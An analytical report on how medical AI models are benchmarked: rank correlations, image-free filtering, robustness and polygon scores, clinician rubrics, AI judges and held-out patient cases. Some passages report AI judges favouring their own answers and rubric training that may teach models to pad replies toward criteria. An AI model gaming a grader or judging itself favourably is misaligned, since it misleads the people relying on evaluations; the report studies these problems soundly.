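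On JAMA, the models rank, from first to last, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o. On report writing, they rank third, second, fifth, fourth and first, respectively. The differences in rank are 2, 0, 2, 0 and 4, and their squares add up to 24, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 144/120, or −0.2.

| | NEJM | PMC-VQA | Report writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD, OmniMedVQA and JAMA (identical orders) | 0.82 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
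| NEJM | – | 0.62 | −0.62 |
| PMC-VQA | – | – | −1.0 |

These correlations don't match the clinicians' map of what each benchmark requires. The models rank in the same order on VQA-RAD and JAMA, which the clinicians put in opposite corners, and in exactly opposite orders on PMC-VQA and MIMIC-CXR, which the clinicians put in the same group.

With only five models, most of the values in the table could be due to chance. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and only a perfect match or a perfect reversal is rare enough to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Leaving out GPT-4o raises the correlation between JAMA and report writing from −0.2 to 0.6. Adding DeepSeek's model, which comes last on both, to the original five raises it from −0.2 to 0.31.

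Many of the ranks also depend on tiny differences. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat o3 on JAMA by one question out of 1,141. The VQA-RAD scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 451, with Gemini three ahead of o3. On PMC-VQA, the top four models are within 1.7 points of one another. If Gu and colleagues used about 2,000 questions, as *OctoMed* did, each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the order of those four is unreliable.

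GPT-4o's change in rank between tasks is harder to dismiss. It came first on report writing but last of the five models on every question-answering benchmark, including JAMA, where it scored nearly 17 points below GPT-5.

### Report writing

GPT-4o also came first or second on each of the preprint's other four measures of report quality, and o3 came last on all four. The correlation with JAMA is −0.2 on three of these measures and −0.7 on the fourth, which compares the findings in the two reports and the relations between them. All five measures share components, so these results are weaker confirmation than five separate tests would be.

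Specialised models did better still. MedVERSA, a medical model trained on images paired with text, scored 1.103 on the RadCliQ measure, and MAIRA-2 scored 0.694. Gu and colleagues attribute MedVERSA's lead to training that taught it radiologists' terms and fine visual patterns. They conclude that progress in answering questions about images doesn't necessarily carry over to writing reports, which requires a model to identify findings precisely, locate them correctly and use the right terminology.

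The scores support that conclusion, but they don't show that GPT-5 reads X-rays worse than GPT-4o. Every measure compares the model's report with one radiologist's report. If the radiologist's whole report is "No acute findings", a model that correctly describes the heart, lungs and ribs in five sentences will match it poorly. A model trained on reports from the same hospital will also have learned the hospital's phrasing. GPT-5 may identify as many findings as GPT-4o but describe them in a style further from the radiologist's. Radiologists could settle this by comparing the two models' reports with the X-rays, without knowing which model wrote each one.

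Gu and colleagues took the results for MedVERSA, MAIRA-2 and the older GPT-4V from *ReXrank* (2024), a public leaderboard for X-ray reports that tests submitted models on public datasets and a large private one. The leaderboard is more informative than MIMIC-CXR alone because a specialised model whose lead came mostly from matching one hospital's style should lose some of that lead on the private set.

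### Why models can rank alike on different skills

Ranking schoolchildren of different ages by height gives roughly the same order as ranking them by vocabulary, because both increase with age. Among children of the same age, most of that agreement disappears.

A developer that improves a model usually improves its medical knowledge, reasoning and handling of images at about the same time. A benchmark that tests mostly reasoning can then rank models much as one that tests mostly vision does. The rankings agree only while these skills improve together. If a developer doubled the medical text in training and left the vision encoder unchanged, the new model could rank higher on the JAMA benchmark without reading scans any better.

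Without images, the five models rank on JAMA in the order GPT-5, o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o. This ranking has a correlation of 0.7 with their ranking on VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, when images are included. Five models are too few to make that correlation reliable, but it shows that two benchmarks can rank models similarly even when one is run without images.

Gu and colleagues are therefore right that the benchmarks aren't interchangeable as measures of ability. However, anyone using VQA-RAD, OmniMedVQA or JAMA to pick the best of these five models at answering questions would have chosen the same one. It would be risky to rely on that choice for a different job, such as drafting reports.

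### Filtering out questions that models answer without the image

Asadi and colleagues tried to make rankings depend on vision. Their B-Clean filter removes every question that any of the compared models got right without the images, and they compare the models on the rest. An optional step, which they didn't use here, trains a text-only model to find patterns in the benchmark and removes the questions it gets right.

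The filter removed 74% to 77% of the questions on three benchmarks. The table gives each model's accuracy (%) before and after filtering.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

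Filtering changed the ranking on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. On both, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed first. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that answers found without vision had partly inflated the original rankings. On MedXpertQA-MM, chance could easily explain the swap, because the two models were eight questions apart before filtering and about ten apart in the other direction afterwards. The change on MMMU-Pro is more substantial because GPT-5.1 lost its eight-point lead, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's five-question lead on the filtered set is too small to show that it is better.

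Luck also accounts for many of the removals. Three models guessing among five options would remove about 49% of the questions, and ten would remove 89%. Adding models to a comparison therefore leaves fewer questions, whatever the quality of the benchmark.

If the text of a question gives the answer away, several models should get it right. Without the images, GPT-5.1 answered 456 of the MicroVQA questions correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 468 and Gemini 3 Pro 335. If those successes were unrelated, all three models would have missed the same 219 or so questions, and they actually missed the same 240. The models therefore seem to have succeeded on largely different questions, which suggests that luck or clues particular to one model mattered more than clues they could all use. The overlap was clearer on MedXpertQA-MM, where all three missed the same 514 questions, compared with an expected 354.

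GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA, or 37 correct answers out of 240, while guessing would give about 48. Random guessing would produce a score this low only about 4% or 5% of the time. The same model, also with access to the images, scored about 75% on the questions that the filter removed. It is unlikely that GPT-5.1 can read microscope images in one group of questions but does worse than guessing in the other.

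The filter itself is a better explanation. For example, a benchmark might have ten questions about tall, thin young men with sudden chest pain, nine of whom have a collapsed lung and one of whom has pneumonia. Without the X-rays, a sensible model answers "collapsed lung" every time, so the filter removes those nine questions and keeps the one about pneumonia. A model that detects a faint shadow on that X-ray, but reasonably gives some weight to the history, will probably get it wrong. Across a whole benchmark, the filter keeps questions whose answers are unlikely given the text, and a model that uses the text sensibly can score below chance on them. Questions with a mistaken answer key are also more likely to survive, because good models tend to miss them with or without the image.

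Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute measures or comparing them with scores of models left out of the filtering. The filter could also skew comparisons among the models used in the filtering, by penalising one model's reliance on typical cases more than another's. Choosing the questions with one group of models and testing a different group would reduce this risk.

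They also suggest measuring how much accuracy a model gains from the images, which uses every question instead of a filtered subset. From their published figures, the gains on MicroVQA are about 18 points for GPT-5.1, 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37 for Gemini 3 Pro. On MedXpertQA-MM they are about 22, 17 and 40, respectively. On each benchmark, the gains rank the models in the same order as the filtered version does, with a much larger sample. But a model that declines to answer when an image is missing will have a larger gain than one that guesses, so reports of this measure should also include the number of refusals.

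### The robustness score

Gu and colleagues took another approach and combined their first five stress tests into a single number. Each test gives a model a fragility between 0 and 1, and the robustness score is 1 minus the average fragility:

*R* = 1 − (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + *f*₄ + *f*₅)/5

Negative changes count as zero in every part of the formula. These definitions are from the 2025 preprint, and the 2026 journal version may differ. The preprint plots the scores in a figure, and the values below come from applying its formulas to its tables. The last two columns show a hypothetical model that always refuses to answer and another that answers every question correctly from the image but refuses whenever the image is missing.

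| Test | What counts as fragility | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Always refuses | Ideal reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accuracy lost on JAMA and NEJM without images, weighted by number of questions | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Text-only accuracy above 20%, divided by 80 points | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Text-only accuracy lost after reordering the options | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | A weighted sum of three changes after replacing distractors | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
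| 5 | Accuracy lost with a replacement image | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | **Robustness score** | **0.83** | **0.95** | **1.00** | **0.80** |

The Test 4 score is the sum of 0.5 times the text-only accuracy lost when all four distractors change, 0.3 times the accuracy gained with images, and 0.2 times the text-only accuracy gained from an "Unknown" option. For GPT-5, that is 0.5 × 0.177 + 0.3 × 0.246 + 0.2 × 0.052, or 0.17.

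The imaginary models show that the score doesn't measure what a hospital would want. The model that never answers gets a perfect score because it has no accuracy to lose. The ideal reader scores below GPT-5 because the same loss of accuracy lowers its score on test 1 and raises it on test 2.

The score also counts some results twice. When Gu and colleagues replaced all the distractors in test 4, GPT-5's text-only accuracy fell by 17.7 points to 20%, which is chance. Test 2 had already penalised the same 17.7 points as accuracy above chance.

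The preprint's figure shows robustness declining as benchmark scores rise. Across the five models, the rank correlation between robustness and JAMA accuracy is −0.9. This is not strong evidence that newer models are more brittle, because four of the five robustness scores lie between 0.82 and 0.85, including 0.85 for o4-mini and o3 and 0.82 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The apparent decline comes mainly from GPT-4o, which refused to answer in two of the tests and had a low starting score in another. The individual results are useful, but averaging them makes it impossible to tell whether a model is steady or merely inaccurate.

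### Averages, win rates and polygon areas

The simplest summary of several benchmarks is the plain average. Across the five question-answering benchmarks in the first table, GPT-5 averages 76.3%, o3 75.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 75.0%, o4-mini 72.3% and GPT-4o 64.3%. A radiology department that looked only at these averages wouldn't learn that GPT-4o did better than GPT-5 on the preprint's report measures. Report writing would be hard to add to the average because 1/RadCliQ isn't a percentage.

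Benchmarks report scores in different units, so *Medmarks* compares models by win rates, which reflect how often a model does better than the others. It covers 61 models in 71 configurations, since some models ran at more than one setting, and ranks them by a weighted average of their win rates. MedHELM also uses win rates. According to a summary from Stanford Health Care, the best of its nine models were DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, each with a win rate of 66%.

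Win rates ignore the size of a lead if a win means only a higher score on a benchmark. Gemini's one-question lead over o3 on JAMA then counts as much as GPT-5's lead of nearly 17 points over GPT-4o. A model's win rate can also change when someone adds another model to the comparison, even though the first model is the same.

*Medmarks* ranks models separately on tasks with a definite answer and on open-ended tasks. Gemini 3 Pro came first on the 19 benchmarks with definite answers but eighth of 12 on the open-ended ones, while GPT-5.2 came fifth on the first set and first on the second. Eight models appear in both published tables, and the rank correlation between their two orders is −0.14. All eight were among the top 12 on the first set, and this restricted range lowers the correlation. The grading may also lower it, because AI models graded the open-ended answers, with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini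 as the main judge, and OpenAI's models took the top two places. To limit any bias toward OpenAI's models, *Medmarks* paired GPT-5 mini with a judge from another company on most of the datasets.

A high rank can also hide the kind of brittleness that the stress tests measure. Grok 4 came third on tasks with definite answers, but *Medmarks* reports that it and the smaller models are particularly sensitive to the order of the answer options.

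In April 2026, Rao, Esmail and Lee proposed a summary score called PrIME-LLM in *JAMA Network Open*. They and their colleagues tested 21 models on 29 standard patient cases, revealing more information at each stage. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, an average over different stages of reasoning may hide areas of weakness, and the new score reflects such imbalances. To calculate it, the researchers draw five axes from a common centre, one for each domain of clinical reasoning, mark the model's accuracy on each and join the points. HealthDay (2026) describes the score as the normalised area of the resulting polygon.

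If *a*₁ to *a*₅ are the accuracies in order around the polygon, and a perfect model gets 1, the area is

(*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁)/5

The next table applies this formula to five invented models. All the figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy in the five domains | Average | Polygon area | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 90 | 81 | 90 |
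| B | 50, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 90 | 80 | 50 |
| C | 80, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 80 | 64 | 80 |
| D | 50, 50, 100, 100, 100 | 80 | 65 | 50 |
| E | 50, 100, 50, 100, 100 | 80 | 60 | 50 |

Model B fails half the time in its first domain, which might be listing the possible diagnoses. The average does not show this at all, and model B's polygon area is only one point lower than model A's. Model D has two serious weaknesses but still has a larger area than the balanced model C. Models D and E have the same five accuracies in a different order, yet their areas differ by five points, so the area depends on which domains the researchers placed side by side. The lowest accuracy is a cruder summary, but it identifies all three weak models.

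Rao and colleagues report that their score separates models better than raw accuracy does. *Μελέτη έδειξε ότι τα chatbots της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης αποτυγχάνουν* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Τα Νέα, gives a range of 81% to 90% for raw accuracy and 64% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) to 78% (Grok 4 and GPT-5) for the new score. Most of the extra separation probably comes from the way the score is calculated. The polygon area of a perfectly balanced model is the square of its accuracy, and squaring 81% and 90% gives 66% and 81%. The wider gap therefore doesn't by itself show that the score measures differences in reasoning that accuracy misses.

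The newspaper also reports that the models failed to give an adequate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time when they had only basic details such as age, sex and symptoms, but named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time with full information. That contrast is more useful than either summary score. The success rate of below 20% on lists of possible diagnoses can't be the figure used in the polygon, at least for GPT-5, because a model with perfect accuracy in the other four domains would still need at least 45% in the fifth to reach an area of 78%. The polygon score must be based on a more lenient measure of the same skill, perhaps one that gave partial credit for incomplete lists.

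## Rubrics written by clinicians to grade answers

Multiple-choice tests score only the option a model chooses. Doctors and patients mostly ask open questions, and a reply can name the right disease but leave out an urgent warning or add dangerous advice. Several benchmarks therefore grade free-text replies with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that clinicians write or approve for each case.

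### How criteria become a score

Suppose the tall young man from the invented question writes to a chatbot himself. His chest suddenly began to hurt an hour ago, he is short of breath, and he has a flight home tomorrow. A doctor writes four criteria for grading the reply, one of them negative.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to go to an emergency department now | +10 | Met | Met | – |
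| Names a collapsed lung as a possible cause | +6 | Met | Met | Met |
| Tells him to call an ambulance if his breathing gets worse | +4 | – | Met | – |
| Says he can take the flight | −8 | – | Met | Met |
| **Total** | | 16 | 12 | −2 |
| **Score** | | 80% | 60% | 0% |

A person or another language model, called the judge, decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is

Σ*w*ⱼ*v*ⱼ / Σmax(*w*ⱼ, 0)

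where *w*ⱼ is the number of points for criterion *j*, and *v*ⱼ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 otherwise. The denominator counts only positive points, 20 in this case. Many benchmarks raise negative scores to zero, as the table does for reply C.

All three replies would probably get full marks on a multiple-choice question about the diagnosis. The rubric deducts four points from reply A for an omission and eight from reply B for unsafe advice, since air trapped in the chest expands as cabin pressure falls.

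### HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

OpenAI released the best-known rubric benchmark, HealthBench, in May 2025. According to The Decoder, the company worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to produce 5,000 realistic conversations in 49 languages, with about 48,000 criteria. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, use of context and whether the reply follows instructions. A GPT model grades the replies. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 conversations that were difficult for the leading models of the time.

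HealthBench Professional followed in 2026 and tests how well models help clinicians. It has 525 conversations and 1,135 physician-written criteria, or about two per conversation. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples came from doctors deliberately looking for weaknesses in the models. OpenAI also overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

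At launch, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside the ChatGPT for Clinicians product and 48.1 on its own. Doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed 63.4% for the new model, 60.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52.1% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and used GPT-5.4 to grade their answers.

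The difficult cases probably didn't cause the doctors' low score, because they were chosen to expose the models' weaknesses. The rubric may have lowered the doctors' score more, if its criteria reward thorough answers and busy clinicians write short ones.

As *ClinEdge* points out, both benchmarks give the decisive evidence as text. A high score on either is therefore not evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

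### Rubrics for cases with images

Two benchmarks from 2026 add images. *IMCBench* (2026) grades conversations about medical images between a model and a simulated patient. *MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses real consultations from JD Health, a Chinese internet hospital. Each consultation is cut off just before a doctor's reply that depended on the patient's images, and the model has to write that reply. The benchmark has 5,620 cases from 64 departments, and each case has 3 to 19 criteria.

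Supplying the images raised the leading models' scores by 14 to 20 points. The few medical models that accept images gained less than six points. Without the images, the leading models still scored 23 to 35, presumably because sensible general advice meets some criteria whatever the photograph shows. Rubric benchmarks therefore need text-only scores as much as multiple-choice benchmarks do.

On a sample of 200 cases, the doctors' original replies scored 50.3 and the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 50.7. Other doctors, who had ample time and reference materials, scored 60.1. These doctors outscored the best model, the reverse of the ranking on HealthBench Professional. The images and the rubrics, which include the platform's length limits, may partly explain the difference.

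Across the full benchmark, the two strongest Claude models met more positive criteria than the original doctors but also triggered more negative ones. A single score would hide that difference. Both the doctors and Claude Opus 4.7 had a possible advantage, because the model drafted the rubrics from the original doctors' replies and then revised them after physicians' comments.

### How far model judges agree with doctors

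Zhou and colleagues had physicians and three AI judges grade Claude Opus 4.7's replies on the same 1,797 criteria. The judges each agreed with the physicians at 0.81 to 0.83 on Gwet's AC1, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. The judges agreed with one another slightly more, at 0.87 to 0.89.

Even so, the physicians gave the replies an average score of 59.5%, while the judges gave 49.3% to 52.7%. Most of the disagreement was about positive criteria, which the physicians more often counted as met. Final scores can therefore differ by 7 to 10 points even when agreement on individual criteria is high. If a judge lowers every model's score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, but this check covered only one model's replies, so it can't show whether that is the case.

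*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) combines 9,217 physician scores from seven studies, covering answers by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. Researchers can use these scores to test whether a judge treats human and AI answers alike.

There is good evidence that judges do not treat all models alike. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. The study compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so that a model would not look biased just because its answers were better.

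All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). The bias appeared with and without a grading rubric, and naming the models reduced it by only about 0.09 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the advantage was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

These judges gave broad scores for qualities such as accuracy and completeness, which leave more room for subjective judgement than yes/no criteria. However, Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work that found self-preference even with objective yes/no rubrics. They measured only how a model scores its own answers, so we can't tell from their figures how much GPT-5.4, as a judge, might favour a newer OpenAI model. Grading the same answers with judges from several companies would show whether a close ranking depends on the judge.

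### Faults in the criteria

Even an impartial judge can be given a badly written criterion to apply. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) used an existing taxonomy, RIFT, to check three clinical benchmarks for eight kinds of fault. The table gives the results for HealthBench Professional, first from GPT-5.4 and then from a majority vote of five models. The percentages are of criteria for the first four faults and of conversations for the rest.

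| Fault | Meaning | GPT-5.4 | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned or rigid | Tests the wrong thing or demands something the user did not ask for | 65.4% | 55.9% |
| Subjective | Relies on a vague term such as "clear" | 40.7% | 16.4% |
| Non-atomic | Bundles several requirements into one criterion | 29.6% | 11.3% |
| Ungrounded | Requires a fact check but supplies no facts or source | 23.3% | 20.6% |
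| Missing criteria | Leaves out something the question calls for | 97.7% | 89.1% |
| Low-signal | Gives similar scores to answers of different quality | 89.7% | – |
| Hackable | Lets an answer score well without being better | – | – |
| Redundant | Counts the same thing more than once | – | – |

These rates are rough estimates. The five models each flagged between 1.6% and 41.9% of rubrics as hackable and between 12.4% and 89.7% as low-signal. They also disagreed about which criteria were faulty (kappas of 0.08 to 0.30), although they agreed well when they graded answers (0.74 to 0.88).

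Some of the flags may not mark real faults. The criterion about when to call an ambulance could count as rigid because the young man didn't ask about that, but patients often don't know which warning they need. The high rate of missing criteria is more believable, since two criteria can't cover much of a medical conversation.

The other two benchmarks had lower rates of bundling. In MentalHealthBench, a set of 1,215 mental-health conversations, one model flagged 3.6% of criteria as bundled and 43.9% as misaligned or rigid. In LiveMedBench, which has 2,756 cases, three models each flagged between 3.8% and 15.9% of a sample of criteria as bundled. Dixit and Hosseini estimate that the true share is between 7% and 19%.

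### Splitting bundled criteria

Dixit and Hosseini then tested whether bundling changes scores. They split each bundled criterion worth *P* points into *N* criteria worth *P*/*N* each, and had the same judge regrade the same answers.

Suppose a six-point criterion covering three tests is split into three two-point criteria, one for each test. If the original criterion required at least one of the tests, a reply that mentions one earns six points before the split and two afterwards. If it required all three, a reply that mentions two earns nothing before the split and four points afterwards. Splitting should therefore lower scores for "at least one of" criteria and raise them for "all of" criteria. A judge that had become stricter or more lenient would move both sets of scores in the same direction.

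The scores on HealthBench Professional moved as predicted. In conversations with an "at least one of" criterion, splitting it lowered the score by 8.4 points when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both answered and judged, and by 15.9 points when GPT-5.4 judged the same answers. In conversations with an "all of" criterion, splitting it raised the score by 18.9 points.

The effects on the whole benchmark were smaller. Splitting both kinds of bundle lowered six models' scores by 1.7 to 2.9 points under one common judge and by 0.6 to 2.2 under another. The ranking stayed the same under both. When the researchers added a seventh model on a smaller set of conversations, two models that were 0.3 points apart changed places under one judge. Bundling therefore matters little when comparing models with well-separated scores, but more when judging how good a model is in absolute terms.

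On LiveMedBench, splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by less than one point. On MentalHealthBench, splitting both kinds of criteria raised most scores, by up to 1.8 points, because 53% of its "at least one of" criteria are penalties, compared with 11% on HealthBench Professional. If a penalty covers any one of three errors, a reply that makes one of them loses the full amount before the split but only a third of it afterward.

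The split version isn't necessarily better. A doctor may want a reply to suggest either of two suitable painkillers, in which case a reply that names one deserves full credit. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that only clinicians can decide which scoring matches the quality of the answers. The experiment covers only bundling, so the effect of the other seven faults on scores is unknown.

### Errors that no criterion covers

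A missing criterion matters most when an answer contains an error that the rubric's author did not foresee. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers from OpenAI's o3 and had another model insert one medical error into each, leaving the rest almost unchanged. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, missed contraindications and false reassurance. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 of the pairs of original and altered answers, and in 80.3% of their reviews judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

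On HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, the original and altered answers most often received the same score. In one example, a hundredfold overdose did not change the score. Counting ties as half, the chance that the original scored higher than the altered answer was 0.599 on HealthBench and close to 0.5 on HealthBench Professional. On HealthBench, this means the original won only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost.

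Rubrics caught wrong treatments and false reassurance more often than wrong doses or thresholds, although clinicians agreed strongly that these errors matter too. This difference is probably because a doctor writing a rubric can foresee a wrong treatment, but not every wrong number a reply might contain. In the invented example, a reply that also recommended ten times the safe dose of a painkiller would lose no points.

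Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each claim against web searches for pairs with tied scores. This caught about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been right, since nobody had verified that the originals were error-free. These gaps limit what anyone can conclude about safety from a rubric score, including one that doctors award by hand.

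### General models against specialised clinical tools

HealthBench was also used in a dispute over whether doctors need specialised AI tools. In *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues compared three general-purpose models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which are built for clinicians. The comparison used 500 MedQA exam questions, 500 HealthBench items and 100 real queries that clinicians had sent to an internal GPT system at NYU Langone Health.

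Twelve physicians graded the answers to the real queries without knowing which system wrote them. Three of them graded each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The table combines scores from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* and the journal's *Peer Review File*.

| System | MedQA (%) | HealthBench (of 100) | Real queries (1 to 4) |
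|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |

On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions. On HealthBench, the gap between them was more than 14 points.

A peer reviewer objected that MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the general models might have seen their contents in training. The reviewer also noted that OpenAI had created HealthBench, that the original manuscript used GPT-4.1 as the only judge, and that a GPT model was among the top performers. In response, Vishwanath and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with a panel of three models from different companies and added the real queries, which had never been public. The reviewer still considered the panel partly circular,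 because its members were also being tested. The team agreed to treat the physicians' grades as the main evidence.

Contamination does not explain the overall result, since all 12 physicians also ranked the general models above the clinical tools on the real queries. It may still have affected the MedQA and HealthBench scores. GPT-5.2 led by almost nine points on HealthBench, which its own developer made, but not on the other two tests, so it may have benefited from that connection.

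Physicians often gave the same answer different grades, though most differences were of a single grade. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.10 to 0.20, where 1 is perfect. UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the queries. Assuming every refusal received the lowest possible grade, it averaged about 3.7 on the queries it did answer, roughly level with Gemini. The rates of harmful content and hallucination did not differ significantly between the systems, but 100 queries are too few to rule out differences in rare errors.

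The source of the queries may also matter, because clinicians who use a general chatbot may phrase their questions differently from those who use a reference tool. OpenEvidence scored lowest for clarity, at 2.84. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) quotes the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, who thinks this kind of grading favours more fluent and conversational models.

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, saying the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and had not disclosed this conflict of interest. Oermann replied that they had disclosed relevant interests under the journal's policies. UpToDate criticised the small sample and the lack of a rigorous clinical reference standard. Spichak reports that OpenEvidence outperformed general models in a later preprint, but that the company had helped collect the data and paid the physicians who graded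 the answers.

### Long answers and training on rubrics

Each positive criterion can add points, so a reply that lists every plausible disease, test and warning will tend to score well. Only negative criteria or a separate penalty for length can lower its score. Ansari and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which some AI judges gave long answers high scores even when they answered unrelated questions.

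OpenAI's recent HealthBench Professional scores include an adjustment for length. *MDIA* (2026), which tested a diagnostic system made of several AI agents, puts the break-even point at 2,000 characters, beyond which an answer loses points, and warns that valid clinical answers often run to 3,000. A length penalty can discourage padding, but also necessary caveats, such as one about a patient's other medicines.

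*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) adjusts scores for length and applies a stricter safety rule, under which any safety-critical error reduces the score to zero. If the advice to fly counts as such an error, reply B falls from 60% to zero. This rule suits medicine better than simply adding up points, but it works only for errors that the rubric names.

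Developers also use rubrics to train models, rewarding replies that meet more criteria. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean company NAVER, describes a model trained partly this way. Its HealthBench Hard score, not adjusted for reply length, rose from 23.8 to 51.5, the highest in a comparison that included leading commercial models. Its multiple-choice scores held steady or improved slightly.

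The same report cites an earlier case in which rubric training raised Qwen3-32B's HealthBench Hard score from 9.5 to 33.2 but lowered its accuracy on the text questions of MedXpertQA from 22.4% to 17.6%. The model may have learned useful habits, such as asking for missing information, while losing some medical knowledge. It may also have learned to write replies that address more criteria. Farrow and colleagues' results suggest a further risk, since rubric training, like rubric grading, does not penalize errors that no criterion covers.

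## New patient cases judged by specialists

Even a carefully written rubric can't show whether a model remembers a case from its training data. Researchers can prevent such recall by using held-out cases, which come from hospitals and stay off the internet. Two Indian projects used such cases in 2025 and 2026. *ClinEdge* (October 2026) had specialists grade chatbots' answers about real patients, most of whom had bone or joint problems. Radiology's Last Exam, or RadLE, tests whether a model can name a diagnosis from an image and compares models with radiologists.

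### What held-out cases protect against

Developers can't train a model on answers that nobody has published, so keeping cases unpublished prevents memorisation. It also prevents anyone from training a small model on thousands of similar public questions, as Asadi and colleagues did with ReXVQA. But the text of an unpublished case can still contain clues that a model could use as a shortcut to the answer.

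Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) collected images for the first version of *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* from radiologists and trainees at several institutions. Reverse image searches found no copies in public datasets. The team turned off data sharing in the chatbots and deleted each conversation before starting the next case, to make it less likely that companies would train on the cases.

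The *ClinEdge* team published four of its 32 cases and held back the other 28. So outsiders can't check whether a held-out X-ray shows the fracture that every system supposedly missed, or whether another treatment would also have been acceptable. The paper says anyone can replay every conversation through a saved link, which would partly solve this problem. But each conversation contains the patient's details and usually the image, so publishing all the links would reveal the held-out cases.

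Although case 18 is published, it is hard to check because the appendix gives every system's marks but not the correct diagnosis. The patient, a 73-year-old woman who had a knee replacement three years earlier, has a painful, swollen knee after a fall. All seven systems failed, and most diagnosed a fracture around the implant, some in the thigh bone and some in the shin bone. A reference elsewhere to the "supposed injury" suggests there was no fracture.

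The held-out cases also become less secret with use, because anyone who tests a commercial model has to send it the cases. The authors' organisation, FutrBridge, invites AI companies to test their models on the held-out set, and the authors disclose that they may offer this as a service. They received no money from the companies they tested. Still, a test that leading models fail is good advertising for such a service, which is another reason to have the grades checked independently.

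### How ClinEdge graded the answers

The cases came from the clinical team's practice and referral networks. Thirty include X-rays or other scans, one has a photograph and one has only text. Clinicians chose each case for a feature they expected to mislead a system that relies on typical patterns, such as a second fracture that is easy to miss or a history that conflicts with the X-ray. The researchers gave each case once to each of seven systems through their public chat interfaces, for a total of 224 evaluations.

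Anurag Sharma, an orthopaedic surgeon, selected the cases, designed the rubric and graded the answers against what had happened to each patient. Nineteen other physicians then reviewed the cases and grades. Sixteen were orthopaedic specialists and none was a radiologist, although almost every case depends on a scan. The paper doesn't mention hiding the systems' names from the graders.

For the 21 free-response cases, the graders decided whether the answer would be acceptable care if someone acted on it. They also rated it from 1 to 5 on four dimensions, with weights of 0.40 for accuracy, 0.30 for clinical reasoning, and 0.15 each for thoroughness and clinical relevance. In Case 14, a 25-year-old man has broken his thigh bone and kneecap in a road accident. Gemini's answer received ratings of 5, 4, 4 and 5, so its score was

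0.40 × 5 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 = 4.55

ChatGPT also passed, with 3.45. Claude, apparently the system that found only the broken thigh bone, scored 2.60 and failed.

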